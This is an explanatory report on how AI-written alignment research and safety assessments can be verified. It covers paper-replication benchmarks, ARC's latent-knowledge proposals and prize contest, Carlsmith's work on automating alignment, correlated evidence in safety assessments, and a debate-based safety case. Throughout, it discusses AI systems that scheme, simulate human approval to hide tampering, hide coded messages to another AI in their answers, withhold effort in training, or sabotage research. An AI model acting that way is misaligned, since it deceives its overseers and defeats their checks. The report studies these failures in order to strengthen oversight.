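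| Type of item | Number | AI grader's F1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best human attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code looks correct | 3,674 | 0.72 | 35.4% | 72.4% |
| The experiment ran | 4,076 | 0.82 | 1.8% | 20.4% |
| The result matches the paper | 566 | 0.94 | 0.7% | 8.9% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted all 20 papers. The human figures come from people who had or were studying for machine-learning PhDs, and cover three of the four papers they attempted.

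Claude's overall score of 21 per cent was the best in the main test. Almost all of it came from code that looked right, which the grader was least reliable at judging. The human attempts averaged 41.4 per cent after 48 hours of work and also produced few matching results. Starace and colleagues have not tested the grader on submissions written to fool it, though persuasive cover notes misled AI judges in the sharding experiments.

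Scores have risen since then. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, reports 63.5 per cent for its Kimi K2.5, but that figure is unverified and may not be comparable. A cheaper version of PaperBench grades only the code, and OpenAI's o1 model scored 43 per cent on that version, compared with 24 per cent on the full test.

### How far agents now get

Newer benchmarks rely less on partial credit. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can reproduce one preselected result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. The best success rate was 41 per cent on papers that came with code, data and trained weights, 27 per cent when agents had to train the model themselves, and 15 per cent when they also had to write the code. None of the four models tested came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so stronger agents might do better.

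Rerunning a working package is much easier. Salunkhe and colleagues report that recent models have effectively solved CORE-Bench, a test that uses only papers whose released code is already known to reproduce the results. The first of the three checks is therefore easy to automate once someone has made the package work.

UniPat AI's *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends the idea to 93 tasks in fields such as chemistry, optics and robotics. It tested ten agent set-ups, including one with GPT-6 Astra. The highest average score was 59 per cent, but no set-up scored above 90 per cent on more than 13 tasks. An agent can build a simulation that runs and gives plausible numbers but represents the wrong physical system, and partial credit can hide this error.

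### What a rubric leaves out

A replication rubric uses the original paper as the correct answer. If the TabPFN agent's paper had been one of the 20, another agent could have earned full marks by repeating its six failed tests and getting the same numbers. Such a rubric doesn't require anyone to check whether those failures justify the conclusion. In terms of the conditions for decomposition, the rubric's items together imply that the replication succeeded, but not that the paper is right.

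The rubric also requires a finished paper and an author who knows which details matter. This works for a benchmark, but new research has no original to compare it with. Someone could write a rubric before the work starts, but they would have to predict which experiments will matter. Items such as "the agent used real data" would have helped with TabPFN, but an item such as "the conclusion follows from the evidence" restates the question that graders find hard to answer.

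The choice of papers also leaves out much of alignment research. Starace and colleagues excluded pure theory, position papers, studies that collect data from people, and work that depends on closed models such as Claude. They acknowledge that other rubrics for the papers they kept, with different items and weights, would have been equally valid.

### How people verify AI-written research

Public AI research systems often don't release enough material for a full rerun. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 working systems, most of them built on language models. Of these, 83 per cent release code, but only 38 per cent release the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a particular run. Only 38 per cent report any method for checking that an idea is new, and lack of novelty was the fault Nguyen found in the proposed alarm. The novelty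 figure is less certain because a second person who classified the systems agreed with the first less often on that question.

The survey ranks kinds of verification in eight tiers. Formal verifiers such as Lean are at the top, followed by tests that a computer can run and experiments in the physical world. The bottom three tiers are human judgement, weak signals and a model's own opinion.

A model's opinion ranks that low for good reason. Salunkhe and colleagues describe a study in which automated review accepted 10 of 45 AI-written manuscripts. Human reviewers then assessed those ten, and 59 per cent of their reviews identified invented or unsupported claims in the manuscripts. In another study, the share of AI-written papers rated comparable to human work ranged from 14 to 82 per cent depending on which model judged them.

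Human judgement is less reliable than Lean, but it can address questions that Lean can't, such as whether five traits are a sensible choice. In the two rejected studies, the stronger kinds of verification did not apply to the most important objections. Ding and colleagues found no system built on language models that had outside validation within its research loop, so people would usually raise such objections late, if at all.

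### Hostile replication

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes that alignment researchers should expect several independent teams to try to break their results, and should treat every safety claim as false until it survives their attempts. These teams would choose the conditions most likely to make a result fail, whereas an ordinary replication repeats the original experiment. For the persona study, a team could pick traits that ought to overlap, measure them without word lists, and test whether training on ordinary text changes the weights in a similar way.

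Navaie looked for signs of independent verification in ten alignment papers and found none. He classified the papers alone, and with so few of them, the true share of verified papers could be as high as 28 per cent. He also counted only verification that the papers cite, which misses any replication published later. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations, but so did the TabPFN agent, which Nguyen praised for its candour but gave the lowest score.

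The proposal would be expensive if people did all the work, and many companies can't share everything a replication needs. Navaie suggests four levels of disclosure to protect trade secrets and dangerous information. AI agents could make replication cheaper, but at present their failure to reproduce a claim is only weak evidence against it. Suppose half of all claims are right, and an agent reproduces 41 per cent of the right ones and none of the wrong ones. When it fails, the chance that the claim is right falls only from 50 to 37 per cent. If the agent reproduces just 15 per cent of the right ones, the chance falls only to 46 per cent. Organisers of a replication challenge at ICML 2026 rechecked every claimed refutation themselves.

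Hostile replication works best when a single success is enough to decide the question. The TabPFN agent claimed that no internal signal can help, so a team would need to find only one that does to refute it. Others could then test that signal on new data without having to judge how thoroughly anyone had searched.

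## Proposals for eliciting latent knowledge, tested by counterexample

Some alignment research offers no experiment to replicate because it produces a definition, an argument or an untried method. One well-documented example concerns latent knowledge, meaning facts that an AI system has worked out but that people can't see for themselves. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. They asked how to train a system to report such facts honestly, and tested possible answers by looking for counterexamples. A single counterexample can refute a proposal on paper, much as one working signal would have refuted the TabPFN agent's general claim.

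### A diamond in a vault

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault is full of machinery for stopping robbers, which the system can combine in ways too complicated for people to follow. The system is built around a predictor, a model that takes a sequence of actions and predicts what the cameras will show afterwards. People can still watch the predicted video and say whether the outcome looks good, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video they would approve.

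The video can look good even when the diamond isn't safe. Some actions might replace the diamond with a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the search would rate them as highly as actions that protect it. More cameras would help, but a capable enough system might find ways to fool those too.

The predictor must somehow take the picture into account to predict correctly that the camera will show a diamond once the picture is in front of it. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a reporter, a second part that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" If the reporter were honest, people could reject a plan that involved tampering without understanding how the tampering worked.

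### One proposal and its counterexample

The obvious proposal is to train the reporter on easy cases. A weak AI system operates the vault, and any tampering is clumsy enough for people to notice, so they can always tell what happened. They label each video with the right answer, and developers train the reporter to give the same answers. Developers hope it will then answer honestly in harder cases. This is plausible because the predictor already represents what is going on, and the reporter only has to translate.

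To build a counterexample, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables linked by arrows, in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that point to it. The predictor's net might record what is at every point in space. The human net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". An honest reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, would find the diamond's coordinates in the predictor's net and pick the matching value in the human net.

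A different reporter, the human simulator, ignores the coordinates. It takes only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. The two reporters disagree only when that person would be wrong:

| What happens | In the training data? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Yes | Yes | Yes |
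| A robber takes the diamond in plain view | Yes | No | No |
| A robber clumsily covers the camera and takes it | Yes | No | No |
| A robber takes it behind a perfect fake image | No | No | Yes |

Both reporters get a perfect score in training, so there is no reason to expect training to produce the honest one. If people mislabel a few videos, the human simulator scores higher than the honest reporter because it reproduces their mistakes. Once in use, the human simulator would approve the tampering that developers wanted it to expose.

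Training might not produce a human simulator, and Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter it would find. But they want a method that works in the worst case, however the predictor reasons, so the possibility of a human simulator is enough for them to reject the proposal.

### The builder and the breaker

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes its method as a game. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a possible predictor and a bad reporter that the strategy might produce. The builder can ask for more detail and argue that the scenario is inconsistent, or that training would find the honest reporter instead. If that fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

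The breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. The last point is easiest to defend when the model correctly predicts the effects of an event while denying that the event happened. Borderline cases, such as whether half a diamond is still "the diamond", don't count as counterexamples.

In the next round, the builder has a person operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label the result. This defeats the simple human simulator. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, but an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates the observer gives a wrong answer in training. The breaker responds with a reporter that checks for all 100 flaws. It does as well as the direct translator in training, but would miss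 an attack based on physics that no person understands.

The builder then uses AI assistants to teach people the missing physics. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that debate and amplification work well enough to make the assistants honest. The breaker answers that training a network may produce knowledge much more efficiently than any process people can follow. For example, a model that predicts how a protein folds may take far less compute to train than one that can also explain why. With a fixed amount of compute, people would still lack some of the predictor's knowledge, and the reporter could imitate these better-informed people.

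Finally, the builder searches directly for the change to people's model of the world that would most improve their predictions. But the best model might have no variable for "diamond". People who adopted it could predict the video but might no longer be able to say where the diamond was.

### What survival shows

Each of the builder's new strategies survived the counterexample that had defeated the previous one, then failed against another. How much a proposal's survival tells us therefore depends on how thoroughly the breaker has searched for counterexamples. Suppose, with invented figures, that one proposal in 100 is sound and the breaker finds the flaw in 80 per cent of the others. Only about 5 per cent of the surviving proposals would be sound. For half of them to be sound, the breaker would have to find the flaw in about 99 per cent of the unsound proposals, and nobody can measure the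 breaker's success rate while some flaws remain undiscovered.

If Christiano and colleagues couldn't think of a counterexample to a strategy, they would consider it ready to test in practice, but not proven. The method saves reviewers the most work on bad proposals, because one counterexample can rule out a whole category of them before anyone writes code.

### Judging 197 proposals

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited the public to play the builder. *Prizes for ELK proposals* set a more precise test than whether a proposal was a good idea. A proposal won at least $5,000 if it could handle every counterexample on a published list, so that the breaker would need a new one. It could win $50,000 if the Center hadn't considered it before and it either was promising enough or took a new idea to break.

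The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports awards of $70,000 after a first batch of 30 proposals. The Center's *ELK prize results* reports a final count of 197 proposals, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. About 28 per cent of the proposals received a prize or honourable mention, but none won the top prize. Most proposals explored approaches the Center had already considered.

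The Center sorted about 90 per cent of the submissions into families and published counterexamples to them. These four families all included prizewinners:

| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Penalize a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes a little | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning |
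| Penalize a reporter for using too many parts of the predictor | It may take fewer parts to work out what a person will believe than to work out what is true |
| Reward a reporter whose answers help another AI system | The reporter can hide a code for the other system in answers that people can't check |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | A predictor may start to model the world in a new way that is harder to translate than to ignore |

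The results don't include how long the judging took, so they don't directly measure the gap between the effort of checking a proposal and the effort of producing one. Sorting by counterexample must have saved time, since a judge who has refuted one proposal in a family can often reuse the argument. But the judges had to decide when two counterexamples were the same. For some proposals in the second row, the Alignment Research Center had a counterexample that was not technically on its list but had the same structure as one that was, and it was unsure whether those proposals deserved a prize.

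In simple versions of the proposals in the third row, the reporter can hide its code in the wording of its answers. The judges thought a channel like that would almost always exist, so they gave these versions only an honourable mention, worth $1,000. Better versions removed such channels, so the breaker had to assume that the reporter could hide the code in consistent stories about things nobody observes, such as events on the far side of the moon. The judges considered that a substantial extra assumption and awarded these versions prizes of $5,000 or more. The amount therefore depended on how far-fetched the judges found the breaker's assumption.

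The Center said that it had made "many fuzzy judgment calls", that its standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest, and that it had no doubt made plenty of mistakes, which it had no time to correct. Because the Center had also framed the problem and written the list, other reviewers would probably have found the judging harder.

### Is the test fair?

Critics can accept every step of a counterexample and still deny that it matters, most obviously because real neural networks are messy and don't reason with a single Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues agree, but reply that a method meant for every possible predictor has to work for one that does reason this way. They also think a realistic predictor would probably do something similar some of the time, and that it would be odd for a method to work on messy systems but fail on a tidy one. They tried several other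 simple models of reasoning and found similar counterexamples for all of them.

The reply is convincing if a method has to work in the worst case. But someone who only wants to make next year's models more honest might reasonably keep a method that fails on an unlikely predictor. The Alignment Research Center says that such failures "may or may not come up in practice". It defends the stricter standard by arguing that methods which rely on people outsmarting AI systems could stop working, with little warning, soon after those systems overtake people. Christiano and colleagues add that worst-case research may even be easier, because researchers can work through simplified examples quickly without waiting for experiments.

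How much computation a solution may use is also disputed. The counterexample about protein folding works only because Christiano and colleagues require a solution to need little more computation than training the original system. They want developers to be able to make their systems honest and still keep up with competitors who don't. A government willing to use ten times as much computation might not accept that requirement, and the counterexample would then no longer refute the proposal.

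The two sides in these disputes disagree about which assumptions a safety method has to work under, even if they agree on what follows from those assumptions. Another round of proposals and counterexamples can't settle that disagreement.

### Judging the work and judging its author

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) distinguishes output-focused evaluation of research, which examines the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. For example, a reader checking whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow the physics, or can look at the professors' reputations and the peer review.

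Most real judgements combine the two. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob probably couldn't invent anything so elaborate. The same story from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. A manager reviewing code may catch accidental bugs but miss deliberately hidden ones, which is fine as long as the manager has good reason to trust the programmer.

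The prize judges could generally assume that entrants wanted to solve the problem. If an AI system trained to win such prizes submitted proposals, the judges would have to examine them more closely, because their flaws might fall just outside the published list.

Carlsmith also sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In some fields they can check whether a number went up, as in Anthropic's experiments with automated researchers. In what he calls normal science, they have to interpret results, but experiments and mathematics limit what they can plausibly believe. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue. He considers the human record in conceptual research much weaker, pointing to philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where people have agreed less and progress has been less clear. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so an AI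 system "at the level of top experts" would have to match some experts' standards rather than others'.

Whether work falls into this category depends on the available tests, not on how abstract the thinking is. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it made predictions that astronomers could check. The work on latent knowledge is unusually well suited to checking. Nobody can yet run the worst-case experiment, but other people can examine a specific counterexample and often agree that it works. A breaker has much less to attack in a claim such as "deception is the main risk from advanced AI".

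### How experiments could help with conceptual work

Carlsmith still thinks that automating empirical research would help a great deal with conceptual research, because people could use it to improve how they evaluate conceptual work. Automated researchers could run large numbers of experiments on which forms of debate and decomposition expose errors, how AI systems behave outside their training, and tools for reading their internal states. They could also study how to detect scheming, in which a system deliberately works against its developers.

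In a small experiment, researchers could give an AI critic the contest proposals without the published counterexamples and count how many of the counterexamples it rediscovers. The critic would have to be one that had not seen them in training. A high score would show only that it finds flaws of a kind people already recognize.

Carlsmith suggests studying how behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to judgements that nobody can check. If people can grade physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, they can train a system on level 1 and see whether it does well on level 2. Success would be some evidence that it will also do well on level 3. He warns that a scheming system could manipulate this evidence.

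The vault example suggests that the test can also mislead when the system isn't scheming. A system that predicts what graders will approve passes levels 1 and 2, where the graders are right, and fails level 3, where they are wrong. A better experiment would include questions whose answers the experimenters know but the graders get wrong. If the system agreed with the graders on those questions, the experimenters would know it was predicting their approval. Such questions are easier to write in physics than in philosophy, where there is often no agreed answer.

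Carlsmith's case for automation is therefore strongest for evaluation methods that people can test on at least some questions. It depends on those methods also working on conceptual questions, and he leaves open whether they do. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he repeats that success at alignment may require a lot of conceptual research.

### Definitions and research directions

Formalization can make a counterexample precise. Christiano and colleagues leave out most details, but say it should always be possible to fill them in, as a mathematician could with an informal proof. Lean could verify, for a particular pair of Bayes nets, that the direct translator and the human simulator agree on all the training cases and disagree on another case. This would remove any doubt about the logic, though few critics dispute it.

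Lean would help less with choosing a definition. Suppose a researcher says that a model "knows" a fact if a short program can read it from the model's internal activity. The direct translator may have to be very long, in which case the model wouldn't "know" where the diamond is, even though it uses the location to predict the video. If the definition allows programs of any length, the program could do the reasoning itself, and the model would "know" things it had never worked out. Lean could check theorems about either definition, but people have to choose between them by comparing each with cases where they already agree on what the model knows, much as Theo tests new Lean definitions against familiar facts.

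The Alignment Research Center has since published a paper on formalizing the presumption of independence, which it described as an open problem central to its approach to latent knowledge. The presumption is the habit of treating two facts as unrelated until someone finds a connection. If 10 per cent of a town's residents are left-handed and 20 per cent wear glasses, a sensible first guess is that both are true of 2 per cent. A formal version needs exact rules for when and how to revise such guesses, and people would again have to judge whether it matched good informal reasoning.

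Decomposition helps locate a disagreement. A reviewer who rejects a counterexample can say whether the model failed to understand the question, gave an answer that was arguably right, or didn't know the right answer. The claim that a strategy has no counterexample is much harder to decompose. Researchers could divide possible predictors into types and check each type, but they would also need to show that their list was complete.

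Questioning helps most in checking these proposals, because the game consists of a builder and a breaker questioning each other. The builder has to say what a strategy involves and can't quietly change it after seeing an objection, and the breaker has to supply details on request. Similarly, the contest accepted a vague idea only if the entrant included a counterexample to it. Other proposals had to be precise enough for the judges to understand how to carry them out.

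None of this shows whether latent knowledge was the right problem to work on. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would have made significant progress on the problem or clearly understood why it was hard. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a later account of the Alignment Research Center's research, returns to the same diamond and describes a new approach. Supporters could see that as persistence with a central problem, and sceptics as a sign that the worst-case standard was too strict. Deciding between them would require an estimate of what the same researchers could have achieved on something else. The contest avoided such questions by rewarding proposals that needed a new counterexample, and the Center warned that failing to win wasn't a consistent sign of a proposal's value.

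## The overall safety assessment: combining many findings into one judgement

Before deploying a new model, a developer has to combine theorems, benchmark scores, experiments and conceptual arguments into one judgement of how dangerous the model is. Bowkis and colleagues call this judgement an overall safety assessment, which can be a long formal document or one person's opinion. They argue that it could go badly wrong even if no AI system tries to sabotage it.

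### What the assessment has to estimate

Bowkis and colleagues picture AI development as a series of agents. People and Agent 1 work out how to align Agent 2, then estimate the probability that Agent 2 is scheming (pursuing a hidden aim). If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys Agent 2, which helps align and assess Agent 3.

The estimate also has to be calibrated. If a developer gives each of 100 models a 2 per cent chance of scheming, about two of them should turn out to be schemers.

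The plan assumes that the first agent isn't scheming, and each later assessment relies on agents that earlier assessments cleared. If every assessment had an independent 5 per cent chance of being badly wrong, the chance of at least one bad mistake in a series of ten would be about 40 per cent.

### How a wrong assessment can look right

The argument's first premise is that researchers can measure alignment only indirectly. To find out whether training has made a model more capable, they can run a benchmark and see whether the score rises. The equivalent for alignment would be to deploy the model where it could do serious harm and see whether it does. Researchers instead use honesty tests, deliberately flawed models and readings of a model's internal activity, and someone has to judge how much these reveal about the real system. If AI agents later invent the measures too, a flaw in one measure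 will affect all the research that tries to improve scores on it.

The next premise is that findings share assumptions, because the agents that produce them have the same weights and training data, the reviewers have the same biases, and the experiments use the same methods. The resulting dependence between findings can be hard to detect. Suppose three tests each miss a scheming model half the time, and any two of them both miss it a quarter of the time, as independent tests would. All three could still miss it a quarter of the time, rather than the eighth expected if all three were independent, and a reviewer who compared the tests only in pairs would not detect the dependence.

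Bowkis and colleagues also argue that the errors left after review are mostly the kind that reviewers tend to miss. Suppose a body of research contains 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious errors but only 10 per cent of the subtle ones. Of the 50 errors that remain, 45 are subtle. Training agents on reviewers' approval makes this worse. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model that it is being tested.

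The last premise is that a wrong assessment might go uncorrected until it is too late. A developer that wrongly clears a dangerous model may learn of the mistake only when the model causes harm.

These premises show how an assessment could fail, but not how often it would. The claim that AI errors are harder to spot than human ones has the least evidence, since the known examples are mostly errors that people caught. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, but expect that to change as agents take on harder tasks.

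### Ten papers with one shared assumption

Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. They give no figures, so the numbers here are invented.

Before reading the papers, a developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the model is scheming. If the shared theory is right, each paper comes out favourable with probability 0.9 for a model that isn't scheming and 0.3 for one that is. There is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong, in which case each paper comes out favourable with probability 0.9 whether or not the model is scheming.

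For a single paper, the probability of a favourable result from a scheming model is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36. One favourable paper therefore multiplies the odds of scheming by 0.36/0.9, or 0.4. A developer who treats the ten papers as independent applies this factor ten times and gets a probability of scheming of about 0.01 per cent.

That calculation lets the theory be right for one paper and wrong for the next. In fact it is right for all ten or wrong for all ten, so the developer should average over the two possibilities only once:

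P(ten favourable papers | scheming) / P(ten favourable papers | not scheming) = 0.9 × (0.3/0.9)¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.1

Odds of 0.1 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 9 per cent, nearly 900 times the first answer. The combined estimate would be wrong even if every paper were free of mistakes and stated its own uncertainty correctly.

| Favourable papers | Chance of scheming if treated as independent | Correct chance |
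|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| 2 | 13.8% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 9.1% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 9.1% |

After the fifth paper, more research of the same kind hardly reduces the risk. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the theory is wrong. The ten favourable papers raise the probability of that from 10 to 18 per cent, because a schemer is guaranteed to look good if the theory is wrong.

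Testing the theory itself would help much more. If a study cut the chance that the theory is wrong from 10 to 1 per cent before the developer read the ten papers, the final estimate would fall to about 1 per cent. Replacing five of the papers with five that rely on a different theory would have the same effect, if that theory also had an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong.

The answer now depends mainly on the 10 per cent figure, which is a judgement. At 5 per cent the chance of scheming would be 4.8 per cent, and at 20 per cent it would be 16.7 per cent. The calculation also requires someone to have noticed that the papers share a theory.

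### Drawing the dependence as a network

Safety engineers have a tool for part of this problem. Bowkis and colleagues point to a 2020 proposal by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby to use Bayesian networks to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. The work on latent knowledge uses the same kind of diagram to model an AI system's reasoning.

A network for the example has one variable for whether the model is scheming, one for whether the theory is right, and one for each paper's result. Arrows run from the first two variables to each paper's result. Without the theory variable, the network gives the wrong answer of 0.01 per cent.

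The network also keeps the number of judgements manageable. Without any structure, describing how 12 yes-or-no variables depend on one another takes 4,095 probabilities. The network needs 42, with two for the starting beliefs and four for each paper. Because the papers here are alike, they can share the same four, so six are enough. Reviewers can then argue about each figure separately and see how much changing it affects the result.

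But a network contains only the connections somebody has thought of. Bowkis and colleagues also warn that the connections can change suddenly. Suppose many papers assume that a model can't manipulate its own training. If a new model learns to do so, all those papers become unreliable at once.

### Why splitting the question doesn't solve it

A safety assessment is well suited to being decomposed into smaller questions, but some of those questions will still be fuzzy. One example is how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to the system the developer wants to deploy. A wrong answer could invalidate every assessment that cites the experiment.

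Reviewers then have to combine their judgements of the parts into one. In most debate protocols this is simple because the argument is deductive, so if every part is true, the conclusion is true. In a safety assessment, each part has only a probability. Suppose a model is safe if four claims all hold, and reviewers correctly give each a 90 per cent chance. If the claims are independent, the chance that all four hold is 66 per cent. If they always fail together, it is 90 per cent, and if no two ever fail together, it is 60 per cent. Reviewers can't tell which figure is right from the four separate judgements alone.

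Bowkis and colleagues conclude that no existing protocol handles this satisfactorily. Prover-estimator debate comes closer than most, because its estimator gives each probability assuming particular answers to earlier subclaims. But it accepts only stable arguments. In the ten-paper example, raising the chance that the theory is wrong from 10 to 15 per cent raises the chance of scheming by about 4 percentage points, more than the 2.5 the stability condition would allow.

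### A safety case based on debate

Three of the four people who wrote that paper had earlier worked on *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which tried to set out what a complete argument for safety would need. It outlines a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Much of the evidence in the outline is hypothetical.

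In this scenario, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman agent for research. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection and does one or two weeks of human work in, say, 12 hours. It sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the data centre. A second copy of the system advises researchers but can't run code, and would need a similar safety argument of its own.

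The top claim is that the agent is honest enough not to cause unacceptable outcomes in this setting, where "honest" means that it gives correct answers. Four claims support it:

1. Training has taught the agent to play a debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays the game that well gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. Its error rate stays low after deployment.
4. An agent with that error rate can't do unacceptable harm.

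Buhl and colleagues divide these claims until each part rests on a specific piece of evidence:

| Claim | Part of the argument | Proposed support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good debaters can exist with realistic computing power | Proof |
| 1 | Training has stopped improving the debaters | Observation of the training run |
| 1 | The main danger is that debaters avoid trying some winning strategies | Left blank |
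| 1 | The debaters are not avoiding such strategies | A method that nobody has yet |
| 2 | A debate gives nearly the same answer as examining every possible argument | Proof |
| 2 | Examining every argument leads to the truth | Theoretical argument |
| 2 | Human judges make few systematic errors | Trial debates, some with known answers |
| 2 | The AI system that imitates those judges is accurate | Tests of its ability to scheme and deceive |
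| 2 | Small errors don't change the conclusion | Left blank |
| 3 | Continued training keeps the error rate low | Evidence that the training is set up correctly |
| 4 | Sabotaging research takes many bad actions | Judgement about possible threats |
| 4 | The agent won't take that many in one run | Calculation |

Proof supports only two of the argument's twelve parts. The paper on prover-estimator debate later supplied much of what those two need, but only for stable arguments, and stability is one of the points still to be filled in. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a method for supporting the first claim a major gap. A debater might be able to make a good counterargument but never make it, so training can't reward it for doing so. The company would then mistake a stalled training run for a finished one. Buhl and colleagues also expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts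 to secure, and they conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques.

Errors may also be related in the fourth claim's calculation. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, one in 1,000 is bad on average, and sabotage takes five bad actions. If errors occur independently, about 0.4 per cent of runs will contain five or more. If instead one run in 20 contains 20 errors and the others contain none, the average is the same but the chance of sabotage is 5 per cent. Buhl and colleagues therefore ask for a probability distribution over the error rate, and reset the data centre to make it harder for the agent to coordinate across runs.

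They suggest combining the debate argument with others, such as those based on tests of the model's behaviour and studies of its internal workings, because several independent arguments might make a decent case even if each has flaws. The later paper explains why that independence is hard to establish.

### Proposed remedies

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to get agents that make these judgements well. One is to train them on a related task that people can check and hope the skill carries over. For instance, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests in the hope that it will then design better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent's predictions won't either. The other way is to improve the feedback, either with better-trained judges and structured discussion or with new debate protocols that handle related uncertainties.

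Bowkis and colleagues also propose reducing the amount of evidence that people have to combine, through what they call compactification. An agent periodically turns a large body of research into a few new outputs that contain as much of the information as possible. A second agent reads only these outputs and tries to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The outputs score higher when its predictions are more accurate, and developers could train the first agent to raise that score. An agent could instead pick out the most important papers, but developers would then have to trust its choice.

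This would save reviewers a lot of reading, and a good summary of the ten papers might state the theory they share, since that helps predict their conclusions. But the score doesn't measure whether the conclusions are true. If the theory is wrong and all ten papers are misleading, a summary that reproduces their conclusions perfectly still gets full marks.

Developers could test remedies like these on questions whose answers someone already knows. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources:

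- questions that an expert can judge but a non-expert can't, so that researchers can measure how much a technique helps the non-expert
- research projects that people finished after the AI system's training data ends, so that it can't have seen the results

In one proposed test, agents estimate the probabilities of related events. Suppose two neighbouring regions each have a 60 per cent chance of flooding next year. An agent that treats the floods as independent would estimate a 36 per cent chance that both regions flood, while one that accounts for their shared river might estimate 55 per cent. Over many such questions, researchers could see which agents combine probabilities well. In another proposed test, one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team tries to find them with an agent's help.

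Such tests would measure skills that developers badly need to know about. But they would leave out the questions that experts also get wrong, which worry Bowkis and colleagues most.

### Replies to the argument

Anthropic's experiments on ten measured failures are partly a response to this paper, because they rely on benchmarks instead of human judgement. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), another version of that study, cites Bowkis and colleagues when it warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

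In an online discussion of the paper, one reader argued that it overemphasizes overconfidence and underemphasizes bad evidence. The reader expected people to give AI-written research less weight because they already know it contains errors, so the main harm would be lost productivity. A million AI-written papers might change people's minds only as much as a few thousand human-written ones, leaving their beliefs close to where they started.

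Careful readers may plausibly behave this way, but discounting each paper separately doesn't fix the calculation. Suppose the developer in the earlier example lets each favourable paper multiply the odds by 0.8 instead of 0.4. Ten papers then give 9.7 per cent, which happens to be close to the correct answer of 9.1 per cent. Twenty papers give 1.1 per cent, although the correct answer is still 9.1 per cent. The developer has to discount the group as a whole, which requires knowing which papers belong to it.

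Another participant was building an interface that lists the assumptions and datasets projects share. If three projects use the same faulty dataset, a reviewer can see that all three are in doubt. The participant had not yet found a version more useful than their ordinary way of working with agents.

Other readers compared the problem with finance. One pointed out that before 2008, analysts priced bundles of mortgages using correlations from a period in which house prices had only risen. Testing the models on held-out data from the same period wouldn't have revealed the mistake. This reader wanted more research on how scientists come to question their framing of a problem, something better methods of adding up evidence can't do for them.

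An engineer who tests physical AI systems thought the hard part was smaller than the paper suggests. Engineers in that field list the situations that matter, measure how many their tests have covered, and keep searching for any missing from the list. This makes part of a vague judgement measurable. The engineer conceded that this approach doesn't help with combining related evidence, and that the hardest cases are systems that behave differently because someone is measuring them.

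### How Anthropic makes the judgement now

Anthropic's 2026 reports show how a developer makes such an assessment. In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". It didn't believe that the model had dangerous, coherent goals of its own or could deceive people well enough to invalidate the evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, supports its case with experience of earlier models, the incentives that training creates, and pre-release tests. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low" but higher than for earlier models.

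In August Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The change shows that the company revises its judgement when things go wrong. But readers can't tell from the words whether its estimate doubled or rose tenfold, and nobody can check whether a rating of "low" is calibrated.

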